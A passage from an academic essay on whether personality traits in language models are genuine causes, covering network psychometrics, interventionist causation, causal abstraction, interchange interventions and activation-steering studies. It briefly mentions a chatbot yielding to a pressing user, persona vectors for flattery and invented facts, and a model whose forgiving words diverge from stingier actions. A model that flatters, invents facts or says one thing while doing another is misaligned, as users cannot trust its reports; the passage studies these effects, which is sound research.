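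They also object that the lines, or edges, in an estimated network are not causal paths. Researchers usually draw an edge between two items if the items have a partial correlation, meaning they are still correlated when all the other items are statistically held constant. Life satisfaction might have many edges because several traits affect it, or because it affects them. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, concede that an edge can join two uncorrelated variables if both affect a third variable in the network. Suppose that talkativeness and good looks are unrelated, and that talkativeness, good looks and chance contribute equally to the number of invitations a person gets. Among people with the same number of invitations, the more talkative ones will tend to be less good-looking, and the partial correlation is −0.5, although neither trait affects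 the other.

Schimmack and Gere recommend structural equation modelling, in which researchers state their causal assumptions first and then check whether the implied correlations fit the data. In a 2019 afterword, Schimmack wrote that network research had so far produced only "pretty pictures" and did not test model fit. His claim about fit was out of date, because *Generalized Network Psychometrics* had already shown how to test a network with the same statistics that researchers use for factor models. His point about causes is valid, but it also applies to his own method, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's result for the life satisfaction scale shows. Schimmack and Gere partly acknowledge this when they ask for data that are informative about causes, such as twin studies.

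Their objection about measurement error is more serious for network studies that use single items. Suppose that talking a lot leads to liking people, which leads to going to parties, with a correlation of 0.6 at each step and 0.36 between the first and the last. Holding liking people constant removes the link between talking and parties, so the network correctly has no edge there. Now suppose that half the variance in the answers about liking people is noise. The correlations of those answers with the other two items fall to 0.42, and the partial correlation between talking and parties rises from zero to 0.22, which adds a false edge to the network. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring each component with several items and estimating a network among the latent components, a method that *Generalized Network Psychometrics* also provides. This brings latent variables back into the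 account, though they are much narrower than extraversion.

Wilt, Condon and colleagues, in *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, agree with Cramer and colleagues that psychologists should not mistake factors for things, but they think biological systems could link the components of a trait. Genes code for proteins, which affect how the nervous system develops and works, and the nervous system influences what people feel, do, think and want. Genes therefore don't directly cause extraversion or answers to test items. Stable patterns in young children and animals fit this idea well, but they admit that the exact mechanisms are unknown.

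Components can influence one another and also share a biological cause. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* combines the two explanations by fitting a latent trait and then a network to the correlations that the trait leaves unexplained. Two agreeableness items, "Am indifferent to the feelings of others" and "Inquire about others' well-being", probably affect each other, but a trait might also influence both. In other cases a direct connection is certain. One health questionnaire asks whether people can walk a few hundred metres and whether they can walk more than a kilometre. Nobody can do the second without the first, so the two answers are related even among people with the same general health.

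Wilt and colleagues also worry that items overlap in content. "Feel anxious" is mostly about a feeling, while "feel anxious when interacting with other people" is about both a feeling and a social situation. An edge between the second item and one about avoiding company could reflect only their shared subject matter. This worry is greater for language models, because a questionnaire may mostly measure how they read the words.

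### What an edge could be in a language model

In people, liking others and going to parties can influence each other because the effects of one party last until the next. A language model with fixed weights retains nothing between separate conversations, so one of its behaviours can influence another only through shared context or through training.

In the simpler case, behaviours influence one another through shared context. Earlier answers in a conversation can affect later ones, and so can notes that an AI agent saves and rereads. This influence runs only forward, so the fourth answer cannot affect the third. The Ising model describes such a conversation badly because its couplings have no direction. Feedback is possible only when a behaviour is repeated. For example, a chatbot might give way to a user, who then presses harder, and the chatbot might give way again with its earlier concession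 now in the context.

In a conversation with a language model, researchers can also run the experiment that is so hard to run with people. They can insert an answer that the model did not give and see whether its later answers change. If they did change, the simple common-cause account of that conversation would be false, because the inserted answer would itself have affected the later ones. Sühr and colleagues came close to this experiment when they fixed the first answer of a questionnaire, though their aim was to get more varied respondents.

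It would still be unclear how the written-in answer affected the later ones. It might act directly on the items most like it, or the language model might infer from it what sort of character is speaking and then answer everything in that character. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test could help to distinguish these possibilities, with the written-in answer as the outside variable. If one inferred trait carries the whole effect, the later answers should shift in proportion to their loadings on that trait. If the written-in answer acts directly on other items, probably only a few closely related ones would shift.

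Instructing a language model to have a characteristic is a poor substitute for writing in one of its answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that telling a model it is 65 years old may also make it answer as someone retired, with an older person's health and income. The researcher would then have changed several attributes instead of one. An instruction to dislike people has the same problem. The model's training text contains many descriptions of people who dislike company, most of whom presumably also avoid parties. If the model then rejects parties, it may only be repeating what it has learned about which characteristics occur together in people.

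Behaviours share weights, so a developer who trains one behaviour often changes others, and fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour very broadly. In these cases the training has acted on something that lies behind both behaviours, so the joint change does not reflect an edge between them. Suppose a developer rewards long replies and the chatbot also becomes friendlier. If the developer later limited the length of replies with a software setting, the friendliness would presumably remain, because the long replies did not cause it.

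For one behaviour to truly influence another through training, the behaviour itself would have to affect what happens next. A chatbot that asks users about their day might get warmer messages back. If the developer trained the next version on those conversations, that version might become warmer because the earlier one had been curious. This is much like the loop in which a talkative person gets invited to parties. But it runs from one version to the next, so it cannot explain why the answers of a single finished version are correlated.

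### Networks estimated from language models' answers

Zhang and Ma compared people with "digital twins", language models that receive information about a real person and answer as that person would. In one of their studies, they built networks from answers to Big Five items and checked whether the items formed the same clusters in both groups. With one of four language models, Gemma-4-31B-it, the twins' items formed the expected five clusters however much the prompt revealed about the person. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, they did so for only one kind of prompt. In every comparison, some items were tied to their clusters more strongly in one group than in the other. More than half of the items differed in this way, and the twins' ties were often stronger.

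Gemma's five clusters appeared even when the prompt gave only demographic facts, although the model predicted individuals' answers much less accurately from those facts alone. The clusters therefore probably came largely from what the model had learned about which statements go together. On a second questionnaire, the items did not separate into the five traits even in the human data. Fewer than half of those items differed between twins and people in the strength of their ties to other items, so the size of the gap between twins and people depends on the test.

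Zhang and Ma also analysed a different kind of network, built from word associations. People and three language models had given their first associations for the same cue words, including 86 from a Big Five questionnaire. Fewer than half of the words in the networks were shared by people and any one language model, although the words grouped in partly similar ways. An edge in such a network records the response to a cue that someone presented, so it is closer to a causal effect than a correlation between two answers is. But the effect is of one word on another, and a language model could associate "party" with "people" without being sociable.

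Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, used two questionnaires about mental images. One asks people to rate how vividly they can picture 32 details from eight scenes, such as a railway station or a friend's face. The other has 21 items about seven kinds of experience, including sounds, smells and emotions. The study compared 2,743 questionnaire responses from people in Florida, Poland and London with those of six language models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. Each model played 200 personas at five levels of imagination, from no mental images to images almost as vivid as sight. From the resulting 1,000 simulations, the researchers chose 600 whose total scores matched the human ones as closely as possible.

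They then added up each item's edges to see how central it was, and checked whether the same items were central in different networks.

| Median correlation of item centrality | Scenes | Senses and feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Between two human groups | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Between a language model and a human group | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The human figures are too high to be a fair standard because some of the human groups share members. For example, the whole Polish sample correlated 0.999 with a combined sample that was three-quarters Polish. Among groups with no members in common, Florida correlated 0.60 with Poland on the scenes and 0.43 with London on the senses. The language models still did clearly worse overall, though one reached 0.55 with the Polish sample when all the items were presented in one conversation.

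In the human networks, items also formed clusters. These matched the seven kinds of experience almost perfectly on the senses questionnaire, and matched the eight scenes more loosely on the scenes questionnaire. In most of the language models' networks, all the items fell into a single cluster. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that human networks reflect memories built up through bodily experience, which training on text does not reproduce. The study's design offers a simpler explanation, because the imagination settings pushed every answer in the same direction. They moved the average total on the scenes questionnaire from 43 to 141, on a scale from 32 to 160. Little in the prompts would have made one persona better at imagining railway stations and another better at imagining faces, so one would expect a single cluster.

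For half of these networks, each item had its own conversation, so no rating could influence another. The analysis still produced edges, at least partly because every answer from a given simulated respondent depended on the same persona and imagination setting. The researchers had put these common causes into the prompts. Partial correlations can therefore fill a network with edges even when the answers cannot influence one another.

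If one trait causes ten items to correlate at 0.40, like those on the IPIP extraversion scale, any eight of them measure the trait imperfectly, so holding those eight constant leaves a partial correlation of 0.40 / (1 + 8 × 0.40), or about 0.10, between the other two. The true network therefore has 45 weak edges, even though no item influences another. Ranjan and Odegaard, like many network researchers, used an estimation method that sets small partial correlations to zero. In a modest sample, such a method may delete some of the 45 edges more or less by chance, and those that remain can look like a few specific connections between items.

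When the items shared a conversation, earlier ratings could influence later ones, and the average total on the scenes questionnaire rose from 92.3 to 97.4. The conversation history therefore probably affected the ratings. But the edges in those networks combine any such influence with the effects of the persona and the imagination setting. Only changing individual ratings in the conversation history would show which ones affected later ratings.

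## What it would mean for a trait to be a cause inside a neural network

An experimenter can test whether one rating affects another by changing the first and observing the second. Testing whether a trait affects the ratings would require changing the trait, and it is less clear what that involves. A neural network contains weights and activations, and none of them is labeled "extraversion". Anyone looking for a trait there needs to know what causation is and what kind of thing in a network could be a cause.

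### Causes as things that one could change

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that bears on Y, would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the two tend to occur together, but pushing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm. In symbols, P(storm | reading low) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading low)), the probability of a storm when someone forces the reading low, is not.

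Woodward spells out "nothing else" in four conditions. An intervention on X must

- fix the value of X by itself, overriding X's usual causes;
- affect Y only through X;
- have no cause of its own that affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
- leave Y's other causes unchanged.

A drug trial breaks the condition about acting only through X if patients recover because they swallowed a pill, whatever it contained. A prompt can break it too. If a researcher tells a language model that it is a cautious assistant who agrees with statements such as "I avoid risks", its answers may change simply because the prompt supplied them. Further training can break the last condition, for example by making the model both more cautious and more inclined to choose high numbers.

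The conditions use causal terms, so they cannot define causation for someone who does not already understand it. They are still useful because a researcher can check them without already knowing whether X affects Y.

On a strict reading, the account also requires a cause to be something that can take different values in the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten, so being a raven would not count as a cause of blackness, though the genes for a raven's pigment would. Similarly, a property that training could raise or lower in GPT-4 is a better candidate for a cause of test answers than "being GPT-4". A causal claim is also unclear if different ways of changing the cause would have different effects. An alignment score that averages honesty and restraint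 has this problem, because a developer can raise it by increasing either one.

### A tendency and its basis

An older objection is that traits only redescribe the behavior they are supposed to explain. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. If extraversion is a tendency to talk a lot and seek company, saying that a chatbot talks a lot because it is extraverted seems equally empty.

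Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue that every disposition has a causal basis, that the basis is distinct from the disposition, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. They define the basis as the property that, together with the right trigger, is causally sufficient for the disposition to show itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Dispositions"). When someone drops a fragile glass, its microstructure and the impact together make it break. Where chance plays a part, as when software samples a token, the basis and trigger only have to determine how probable the outcome is.

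David Armstrong held instead that a disposition is identical with its basis. If so, fragility causes the breaking, because fragility is the microstructure. On either view, someone who says that extraversion causes answers still has to find its basis.

A language model's sociable replies have some basis, because the weights and the context together fix the probability of every possible next token. But if the basis of extraversion were all the weights, it would also be the basis of the network's spelling and arithmetic. To explain anything, a trait needs a narrower basis, one that could change while the arithmetic stayed the same. For a questionnaire to be valid, that basis must also produce the questionnaire answers. If sociable replies and sociable self-descriptions have separate bases, the answers may predict the replies but do not measure the tendency behind them.

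The basis may also differ between language models, much as a wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile but have different microstructures.

### Where a trait could be

At least four things could serve as the basis, or bearer, of a trait in a language model.

| Bearer | What varies | When it varies | Items it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Some quantity that depends on many weights | During training, and from one trained network to another | All items, in every conversation |
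| A direction in the activations | How far the activations lie along it | At every token | Items whose processing uses that direction |
| A character that the context sets up | What the speaker is like | From one conversation to another, or when the text reveals more about the speaker | All items that the network answers as that character |
| A pattern with no single location | A quantity that follows from many parts together | Whenever the relevant parts change | Items whose processing involves those parts |

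The weights are the natural place to look for a lasting trait, since they stay the same from one conversation to the next. But a large network has billions of weights, so an experimenter can't adjust them as a single quantity. The trait would have to be some quantity that depends on them, such as how much they raise the probability of talkative replies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method for splitting the weights into components and identifying the few that matter causally each time the network processes a text. If the answers to "Start conversations" and "Don't talk a lot" depended on different components, a language model could give the same answer to each item every time without a single trait causing both answers.

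The activations in one layer are a list of numbers, so they mark a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in this space can correspond to a characteristic, and distance along it to the characteristic's level. A correlation between a direction and extraverted text doesn't show that the direction affects anything. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out that reading a property off the activations shows only that the property is present, and they cite findings that the directions that reveal a concept differ from those that change it.

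A direction may affect some items and not others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers and looked for partial sums in each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In the layers between, no single partial sum accounted for all the inputs, which suggests that the network had reached different stages for different inputs. Similarly, a caution variable might affect the answers to only six items out of ten, and you could not tell from the total score which six they were.

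The trait could also belong to the character the language model is playing, as in the account Marks and colleagues suggest. The network would infer from the context what sort of character it is playing, and that character's traits would then affect everything the character says. Within one conversation, those traits could be a true common cause of all the answers. When each item has its own conversation, the network has to infer the character again each time and may not arrive at the same one.

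*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit to show that a network can have a variable that it does not store anywhere. The circuit takes two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One part records whether the left-hand pair matches, and another records the final answer. No part records whether the right-hand pair matches, but this follows from the other two facts. To set this hidden variable, an experimenter has to change how part of the circuit computes its value, because there is no stored number to overwrite. Geiger and colleagues concede that one might deny that the circuit really works by comparing the right-hand pair.

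### Causal abstraction step by step

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether something in a network functions as a variable such as caution. The test has four steps.

1. Treat the network as a set of variables (inputs, activations and outputs), each of which it computes from earlier ones.
2. Write a simpler causal description of the same behaviour that includes the variable of interest. For example, the context might determine the level of caution, which then determines the answers.
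3. Choose a mapping that translates the network's activations into values of the variables in the simpler description.
4. Intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the result. Then make the corresponding intervention in the simpler description and compare.

The simpler description is an abstraction of the network if the two results agree for every intervention that the mapping covers:

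translation of (network after intervention) = description after translated intervention.

An experimenter who sets activations to arbitrary values may put the network into a state that no text would produce. Researchers therefore usually rely on interchange interventions. They run the network on one text, the source, and copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable. They then run it on another text, the base, and paste that part in. If h stands for the activations and π picks out the relevant part, the new activations are

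h_new = πh_source + (1 − π)h_base.

Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network then gives the output that the simpler description predicts.

### A network with a caution variable

Imagine a tiny network that reads two facts about a character and answers one questionnaire item on a five-point scale. The input p is 1 if the character double-checks its work and 0 if not, and q is 1 if the character asks before acting and 0 if not. The keying k is +1 for the item "I avoid risks" and −1 for "I act on impulse". Two units compute

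u₁ = 2p + q and u₂ = p + 2q,

and the rest of the network computes

answer = 2 + |(u₁ + u₂)/3 − 1 + k|.

The simpler description is

caution = p + q, answer = 3 + k(caution − 1),

which has the same form as Meyer and colleagues' equation without the bias and the error. The network and the description give the same answers to all eight possible inputs. So far this shows only that they behave alike, since the network might reach its answers in some other way.

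Under the proposed mapping, caution is (u₁ + u₂)/3. To interchange caution, the experimenter replaces the base's sum of the two units with the source's sum and leaves the base's difference between the units unchanged. Suppose the base character only double-checks its work, so its units are 2 and 1 and its caution is 1. The source character has both habits, so its units are 3 and 3. The swap raises the base's sum from 3 to 6 and leaves the difference at 1, so the units become 3.5 and 2.5 and caution becomes 2. The table shows the answers for this base.

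| Habits in the source | Item | Before the swap | Prediction | After swapping the sum | After swapping u₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "I avoid risks" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Both | "I act on impulse" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Neither | "I avoid risks" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Neither | "I act on impulse" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |

The eight inputs form 64 pairs of base and source. Swapping the sum gives the predicted answer for all 64, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Swapping u₁ alone gives the predicted answer for only the 16 pairs in which the two characters have the same habits and the swap changes nothing. Caution therefore corresponds to a direction across both units rather than to either unit alone. Swapping the sum also moves the answers to the two items in opposite directions, as changing a trait should.

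Even with no swap, the model would give the predicted answer for 24 of the 64 pairs (37.5%), because the base and source often have the same level of caution. An interchange accuracy of 40% would therefore be almost worthless here, and any published accuracy needs such a baseline for comparison.

In a real network, where no formula gives the right direction, a method called distributed alignment search learns it from examples. It adjusts a rotation of the activation space until as many swaps as possible produce the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues describe using it on a trained network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. Researchers could not match the intermediate steps to any groups of units until they rotated the activations.

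### How any network can match any algorithm

Learning the mapping creates a serious problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can take any form, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. An algorithm here is a simpler causal description, like the one that includes caution, and the interventions are interchanges. The proof assumes that all the possible inputs could be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them apart, that for any given output each layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

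If every text leaves its own distinct activations, a complicated enough mapping can work like an enormous lookup table. It identifies the two texts from their activations, finds what the algorithm would output after the swap, and selects activations that make the network output the same thing. This makes the algorithm appear to be in the network when only the mapping computes it.

In addition to the proof, Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. When the mapping was a neural network with several layers, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for untrained language models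 with random weights.

The largest of these language models began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, even before any training. A flexible mapping can evidently supply the ability to solve the task as well as the algorithm. The proof does not cover the earlier stages, because it assumes that the network can already solve the task.

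Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple theories of what it takes to run a program are trivial, because they imply that almost any physical object runs almost any program. Personality testing faces a similar problem. With a flexible enough mapping, a researcher could find a variable for extraversion, or for black bile, in any language model that answers the items. If that were enough for a trait to exist, any trait would meet the causal theory's requirement that the trait exist.

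### Ways to exclude empty matches

Many researchers allow only linear mappings, such as the rotation that picks out caution in the toy network. The Pythia results give some support to this restriction, because linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained language model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training. Muratore and Mathis use only linear mappings because of Sutter and colleagues' result.

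Restricting the search to linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a large pre-trained language model stored non-linearly, but they cited small networks that store information this way. A realist about traits has no reason to think a trait is unreal because it follows a curve in activation space, so a failed search that used only linear mappings is inconclusive.

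Linear mappings can also make a network appear to use a variable that it does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made up a false rule of grammar under which a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are". No competent language model follows this rule. Yet they found a linear mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, through which the subject's gender controlled the verb in a Pythia language model. The network had one direction that separated men from women and another that made plural verbs more likely. The mapping linked the two, although the network did not use gender to choose the verb.

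They found something similar in a more plausible case, a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping its value changed the sums that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced, just as changing a real carry would. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping had found lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the network hardly relied on them, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

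The same mistake would be easy to make with personality. A network might have one direction that separates sociable characters from shy ones, and another that pushes answers towards whatever is socially desirable. A mapping that combined the two could make sociability appear to control the answers. Reverse-keyed items would not reveal the error, since they cannot detect socially desirable responding.

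Another option is to fix the mapping before looking at the results, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does. A fixed mapping cannot overfit because it isn't trained, but researchers who use one can find variables only where they chose to look. In the toy network, a researcher who had chosen to look at individual units would have missed caution.

A mapping that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that are not in the table. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping is very complicated, but they think the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it helps to predict what happens in new cases. For instance, a child who uses a general method to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of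 faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

This seems right about explanation, but it creates a problem for a realist. How far a mapping must transfer depends on what the researcher wants to explain, and whether a trait exists should not depend on that. The realist's best answer is that a trait is real because the network uses it, and that transfer is only evidence of this use. A quantity that the later layers of the network use will probably keep working when the names or items change, while one that exists only in the mapping probably will not.

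Researchers can also penalize complexity, and prefer a less accurate mapping if it is much simpler. The penalty for a lookup table would then outweigh what it explains. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers who train small networks to read information off activations faced the same trade-off and never settled it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes finding a general measure of computational simplicity for parts of a network as an open problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one mapping may connect a network to an algorithm, even when both are given.

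If the penalty for complexity is only a convention, then so is the judgment that a trait exists. This matters less in clear cases, because a single direction that works for hundreds of items is by any sensible measure simpler than a table with an entry for each text. But in less clear cases, two careful researchers could disagree about whether a network has a trait, and nothing further would settle the question.

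### Conditions for a trait to cause item responses

Putting the interventionist account together with these problems gives seven conditions for saying that a trait causes a language model's answers.

1. The trait can take different values in the same network, and researchers can specify what varies and when.
2. Its definition does not mention the questionnaire, and it also affects behaviour elsewhere.
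3. An intervention that meets Woodward's conditions changes the answers, moving forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. If the trait is to fit the reflective model, the changes must also follow the loadings.
4. The network uses the trait in normal operation, so holding it constant removes the differences in answers that it is supposed to explain.
5. The mapping that picks it out is simple and works for items and contexts that played no part in finding it. The same search does much worse on a network with random weights.
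6. If the scores compare several language models, the trait differs between them, and those differences account for the differences in scores.
7. The wording of the test does not itself create the trait.

The condition about comparisons is separate because an interchange test is run on one network at a time. Even if a trait affects every network's answers, it cannot explain why their scores differ if they all have the same level of it.

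The condition about wording is easy to overlook because a trait that the test creates could meet most of the other conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary triangle, invented by the philosopher Sungho Choi, that turns into a rectangle when someone starts to count its corners. The person would correctly count four corners, but the figure had only three before the counting began. A prompt that begins "I see myself as someone who" might similarly make a language model set up a character who describes itself and has a definite level of extraversion. That level could then cause every answer, and an interchange test within the questionnaire would confirm this, even though the character might exist only during the test.

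An interchange between settings could check whether the test prompt changes the level of the trait. The experimenter would copy the level from an ordinary conversation, such as one about a spreadsheet, into the network while it answers the questionnaire. If the answers change, the test prompt had altered the level. If they stay the same, the level was probably the same in both settings, provided that copying in a very different level does change the answers.

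A questionnaire whose wording slightly changed the trait it measures would do little harm. A cold thermometer slightly cools bath water but still shows which of two baths is warmer. Likewise, a questionnaire could shift every language model's extraversion a little and still rank the models correctly, but it could not rank them correctly if its wording gave them all the same character.

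## Experiments that change a trait and measure the answers

Researchers who try to change a trait inside a language model mostly use steering. They find a direction in the activations that seems to correspond to the trait, and add some amount of it while the network processes a text:

new activations = old activations + α × v.

Here v is the steering vector and α is the dose. If v corresponds to extraversion, a positive dose should make the language model more extraverted and a negative dose less so. If extraversion causes the questionnaire answers, the answers should change too. Steering allows any dose, whereas interchange interventions can only copy in values that the network computed for another text.

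### What a good intervention needs

The direction v should come from material other than the test. Suppose a researcher calculates v by comparing a language model's activations when it agrees and when it disagrees with the item "Am the life of the party". Adding v will probably raise agreement with that item whether or not the model has anything like extraversion.

Answers to the items should then change in the pattern the trait predicts, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items moving in opposite directions. The table compares an intervention that raises extraversion by half a standard deviation with one that only raises agreement, by 0.3 points on every item.

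| Item | Loading | Change if extraversion rises | Change if agreement rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Am the life of the party" | 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| "Start conversations" | 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| "Don't talk a lot" | −0.7 | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| "Keep in the background" | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.30 |

After reverse-scoring, the rise in extraversion adds 1.30 points to the total and the rise in agreement adds nothing. On a test with only the two forward-keyed items, they would add 0.70 and 0.60 points respectively, so a researcher could easily mistake one effect for the other.

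Researchers also need to try several doses. Doubling a small dose should roughly double the change in the answers until they approach the end of the scale. Large doses turn the text into gibberish, so an effect that appears only at the largest dose may just reflect damage. Almost any disturbance changes some answers, so the effect should also be much larger than that of random directions added at the same strength.

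Scores for other traits should change little. If they change a lot, v may correspond to something broader, such as favourable self-description. Behaviour outside the questionnaire should also change. If it doesn't, v may represent only a way of answering questionnaires.

Psychologists can rarely run such a clean experiment on people. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that psychological interventions are typically fat-handed, meaning they change several things at once. Experimenters cannot directly lower a person's self-control, so they have to use instructions or situations. In research on whether self-control runs out with use, people might have to resist eating cookies before they work on a difficult puzzle. If they then do badly, their self-control may have run out, but resisting the cookies may also have annoyed them or made them less motivated.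 Psychologists can measure such states only indirectly, so they cannot easily check what else resisting the cookies changed.

A steering vector can be fat-handed too. Researchers often calculate it by averaging the activations over texts that express a trait and subtracting the average over texts that express its opposite, so it includes every consistent difference between the two sets. If the sociable texts are also longer and more cheerful, v includes length and cheerfulness. With a language model, however, researchers can find directions for some of these unwanted differences, subtract them from v and test what is left.

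A soft intervention shifts a variable but leaves its usual causes at work. Steering is soft because it adds the vector v to whatever the context has already produced. Woodward's conditions require a stricter intervention, such as setting the position along v to a fixed value regardless of context. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that interventions on people are probably soft too.

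### Steering what a language model says about itself

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. They used these explanations as character descriptions and recorded the model's activations while it answered ten general questions in line with each description. For each Big Five trait and each layer, they used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the characters' scores. These directions also separated adjectives that describe high and low levels of each trait, so they captured more than the questionnaire's wording.

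To test steering, Frising and Balcells showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that described it best. As the dose rose, the most reliable version of the extraversion vector moved the model's choices in steps from introverted to extraverted. A habit of agreeing cannot explain this shift, because the model had to choose exactly five statements at every dose. A tendency to describe itself favourably could explain it, since "I make friends easily" sounds better than "I have little to say". The test was only partly independent of the vector, because half of the statements came from the questionnaire that had supplied the characters' scores.

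The effect disappeared when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended replies, such as an account of a difficult decision, though Frising and Balcells judged these by reading them, without a numerical measure.

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three smaller language models along eight dimensions from Carl Jung's theory of personality types. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the gap between the lowest and highest scores they could produce ranged from 9.6 to 52.6 points. Some of this could be response bias, because their scoring rule gives forward-keyed items a weight of 0.7 and reverse-keyed items only 0.3. One extra point of agreement on every item therefore adds 25 × (0.7 − 0.3),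 or 10 points, with no change in any trait. That would be enough to produce the smallest gap, but not the largest, since even switching from strongly disagreeing with every item to strongly agreeing with every item adds only 40 points.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, obtained much stronger effects on open text. They tested 14 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each Big Five trait, they had a language model write 500 first-person statements expressing the trait and 500 expressing its opposite, and they used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the steering vector. They then increased the steering strength until the replies stopped being fluent. The models answered questions about what they would do in imaginary situations, and GPT-5.1 scored the replies. In 11 of the 14 models, steering changed the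 replies more than an established method of prompting for personality did.

Frising and Balcells may have seen so little effect because they added the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt. Blas and colleagues added it at every token of the reply, and the effect was weaker when they added it only at every second, third or fourth token.

Blas and colleagues also tested ten evenly spaced doses for each trait, upwards and downwards, in the 13 models that they could steer, which gave 130 dose-response curves. In 89% of them, a straight line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the trait score. The response was graded, as one would hope, but the classifiers that scored it were trained on the same statements as the vectors. The curves may therefore show mainly that adding the typical style of some statements to a text makes it resemble those statements.

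Another doubt is that a vector may change what the model writes about without changing a trait. In one demonstration, they asked Llama-3.1-8B for a short essay on *Finding Nemo*, a children's film about a fish who searches for his lost son, and added a vector for sadism partway through. The essay then described the father as a sadist who enjoys his son's suffering. Sadism had become part of the essay's subject, which is different from the writer becoming sadistic. A vector that makes a topic more prominent in whatever the model writes would also change its answers to "I" statements, without representing a trait of the model or of the Assistant.

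Steering one trait also affected the others. A straight line accounted for at least 75% of the variation in 96% of the curves for the steered trait and in 56% of the curves for the other four. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. No language model showed all the links that Blas and colleagues checked. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as they tend to in people, in only one.

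Blas and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a gap between what language models have learned and human psychology. But the human correlations come from comparing people, while steering changes a single network. If agreeable people are often conscientious because both traits depend on upbringing, making one adult more agreeable would not necessarily make them more conscientious. Even a perfectly precise intervention could therefore fail to reproduce the human correlations.

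### Whether behaviour changes as well

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term "persona vectors" in 2025 for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They used these vectors to detect and change flattery, invented facts and "evil" in language models. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) applied the method to economic games, where they could measure amounts of money as well as rate the model's words. They derived an altruism vector without using the games, by having Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions and taking the difference between the activations.

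In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a dose of 3, so the vector evidently changed a decision as well as the way the model described itself. Negative doses did not have the opposite effect, because the model's offers in this game and in a bargaining game rose again below −2. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be two ends of one line in the activations.

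A vector for forgiveness moved the model's words and actions in opposite directions. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously broken that trust, higher doses led the model to write more about rebuilding confidence, and another language model rated its replies as more forgiving. Judged by the ratings alone, the intervention would have seemed to work, but the model sent the partner less money, often about $30, and described this as a careful first step.

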